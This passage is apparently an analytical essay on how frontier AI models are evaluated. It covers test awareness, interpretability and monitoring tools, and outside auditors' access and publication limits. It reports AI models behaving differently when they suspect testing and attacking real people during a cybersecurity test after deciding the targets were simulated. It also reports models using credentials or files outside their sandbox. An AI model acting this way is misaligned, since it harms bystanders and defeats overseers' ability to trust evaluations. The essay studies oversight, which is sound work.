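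Anthropic has tried to get closer to this by examining the model's internals. cheema (2026) discusses the results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with tools for reading the internals reviewed transcripts of safety tests, and another model scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for test awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings linked this awareness to something the model chose to do. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, against 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the figures don't show the size or direction of the effect of this awareness. The criticism is fair because 43% could mean many trivial changes or some very serious ones.

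Tests can make a model look either better or worse than it is. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two ways in which results could be too favourable: a model might hide a dangerous ability, or act more honestly and cooperatively than it would in ordinary use. But RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also found a difference in the other direction. Models that scored higher for "metagaming", roughly reasoning about how someone will assess them, heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar test cases. A developer who looked only at the tests would have underestimated how often these models heeded warnings in real work.

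A model can also mistake real targets for simulated ones. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in cases where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Otherwise testers could dismiss a failure that would recur whenever the model made the same mistake in real use.

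More realistic tests would help. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic now bases some scenarios on real internal transcripts and runs them on realistic infrastructure, though it doesn't consider this sufficient. Realism can also conflict with safety, because a test connected to the real internet is more like ordinary use, but a model that misbehaves there can hurt someone. Anthropic believes its security incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI tries to make training and testing both safe and realistic by using stored web pages, which will work less well if models learn to tell them from the live web.

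Even if models couldn't recognise tests, nobody could test everything they might do. OpenAI says it wants to know how models will behave in "far more situations than we can ever test", so it combines fixed tests with monitoring during real work and with AI agents that search for failures. Monitoring partly avoids the problem because the tasks are real, but it often relies on reading the reasoning that models write as they work. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

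Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that developers overstate the reliability of current alignment assessments. Anthropic partly agrees. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise that they are being tested more often than the company believes. The report gives four lines of argument for its claim that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely: the alignment assessment, experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, and an analysis of the training that the company used. Several lines of argument are safer than one if they fail for different reasons. But if the company judged its earlier models partly by tests that those models could recognise, test awareness could weaken both the alignment assessment and the argument from experience.

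### Whether looking inside is the remedy

If people can't rely on what a model does in tests, examining its internals seems a natural alternative. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for this in "The Urgency of Interpretability" (2025). He thought it unacceptable for humanity to remain ignorant of how such powerful systems work, and hoped for something like a brain scan that would reveal a model's tendency to lie or seek power. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Horvitz and West also argued for understanding AI's internals in a 2026 editorial in *Science*.

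Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in "Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI" (2025) that a search that finds no deception can't show that there is none, because current interpretability methods make errors and leave parts of a model unexplained. He still wants to use them as one layer of protection among several, and doesn't think that tests of behaviour are reliable enough by themselves either. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott were more pessimistic in "The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability" (2025). They argued that a network is a complex system, like the weather or a brain, and that people may never compress its workings into an account short enough to understand. They recommended studying broad patterns in a model's internals instead of tracing its mechanisms piece by piece.

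Even if these positions are correct, interpretability can be very useful in practice, because finding a fault requires much less understanding than ruling one out. Safety assessments have so far used it mostly to find faults.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such use at Anthropic. An *activation* is a list of numbers that a language model computes while it processes an input. The researchers train one copy of a language model to turn an activation into a written description, and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Both copies get a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. The second copy can't closely rebuild an activation from a description that leaves out most of the information, so the descriptions tend to become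 more informative during training.

Anthropic used this method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so, which the auditors couldn't have learned from its words. Tests of behaviour lack this kind of evidence. The researchers also tried the method on a deliberately misaligned model. AI agents with access to the descriptions were better than other agents at finding what was wrong with it, and could succeed even without seeing its training data.

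However, the descriptions are post hoc explanations written by another opaque model, so Durán and Jongsma's objection to such explanations applies to them. The training does not directly reward readable or faithful descriptions, and the two copies could in principle converge on wording that works for them but misleads people. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore check their findings with independent methods, such as varying the prompt and observing the model's response. The descriptions can help testers decide what to test, as can a heatmap that highlights a stray word on an x-ray.

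OpenAI's routine monitoring uses simple classifiers that inspect a model's internal activations at every step of its output, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If one detects a suspicious pattern, automated investigators look at the model's actions and reasoning, and alert people if necessary. OpenAI estimates that the whole system adds 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. The classifiers can raise an alarm without anyone understanding why the model behaved as it did. Like a sepsis alarm, they need testing for missed cases and false alarms.

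A clean result from such a tool is harder to interpret. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault, and an inspection would find 60% of such faults and never raise a false alarm. If the inspection finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to about 4%, still well above the 1% that the developer would need to reach if the possible harm were 99 times the benefit. The true detection rate is also unknown. Researchers can measure how often a tool finds faults they planted, but faults that arise by accident may be harder to find.

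The doubters therefore seem right that interpretability can't yet establish that a general-purpose model is safe. But Amodei's argument identifies a weakness in the case for opaque AI. Checking a mole classifier's answers against biopsies is enough to test it, but a general-purpose model might recognise its tests, and evidence from its internals can then reveal what more tests of the same kind would miss. Testers can use that evidence without understanding the whole model, but they need access to the internals.

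### What outside evaluators can see and publish

Most deployers of a general-purpose model can test how well it does their own task, but can't inspect its internals or find out how the developer trained it. They have to rely on the developer's evidence for premise (5), so it matters how much of that evidence outside evaluators can see.

"Testing from outside" can mean testing without examining the model's internals or testing by people outside the company, and either can happen without the other. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argued that outside auditors who can only send a model inputs and read its outputs will miss too much. They wanted auditors to be able to examine and modify the model's internals and to see information about its training data, development and deployment. They suggested that companies could protect their secrets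 by giving this access on secure premises or through controlled software.

Companies have begun to provide more of this access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given employee-like access to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

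OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the main terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by rewards) | One training run at first |
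| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are, and what they leave out | Six weeks at first, with no public results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | Models' internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |

These assessors can see much more than someone who only types questions into a chatbot. Depending on the assessment, OpenAI gives them unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and lets them talk to its researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That covers much of what Casper and colleagues asked for.

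The assessors' access is still less than the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. Von Arx thinks talking to employees helps evaluators discover what they have overlooked. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

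The limits on publication affect how much the public can learn from a favourable report. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. These protections are useful because readers will at least know that part of the evidence is missing, but they don't reveal a problem that an employee would have mentioned if Apollo had spoken to them.

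thezvi also objects that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. This is a serious omission for a company whose argument depends so much on limits and monitoring. An assessor could find that a model behaved well in every test, and still not know whether staff had given it more permissions than the safety review allowed.

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication, and even a short delay could matter because models change quickly. AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 in July. By November, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2, which used credentials or files outside its sandbox in 3.1% of the company's test scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Anyone relying on a report about the older model would have greatly overestimated how often the newer one did this. A later version could do it more often, so evaluators need to examine each new version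 before the developer gives it more access.
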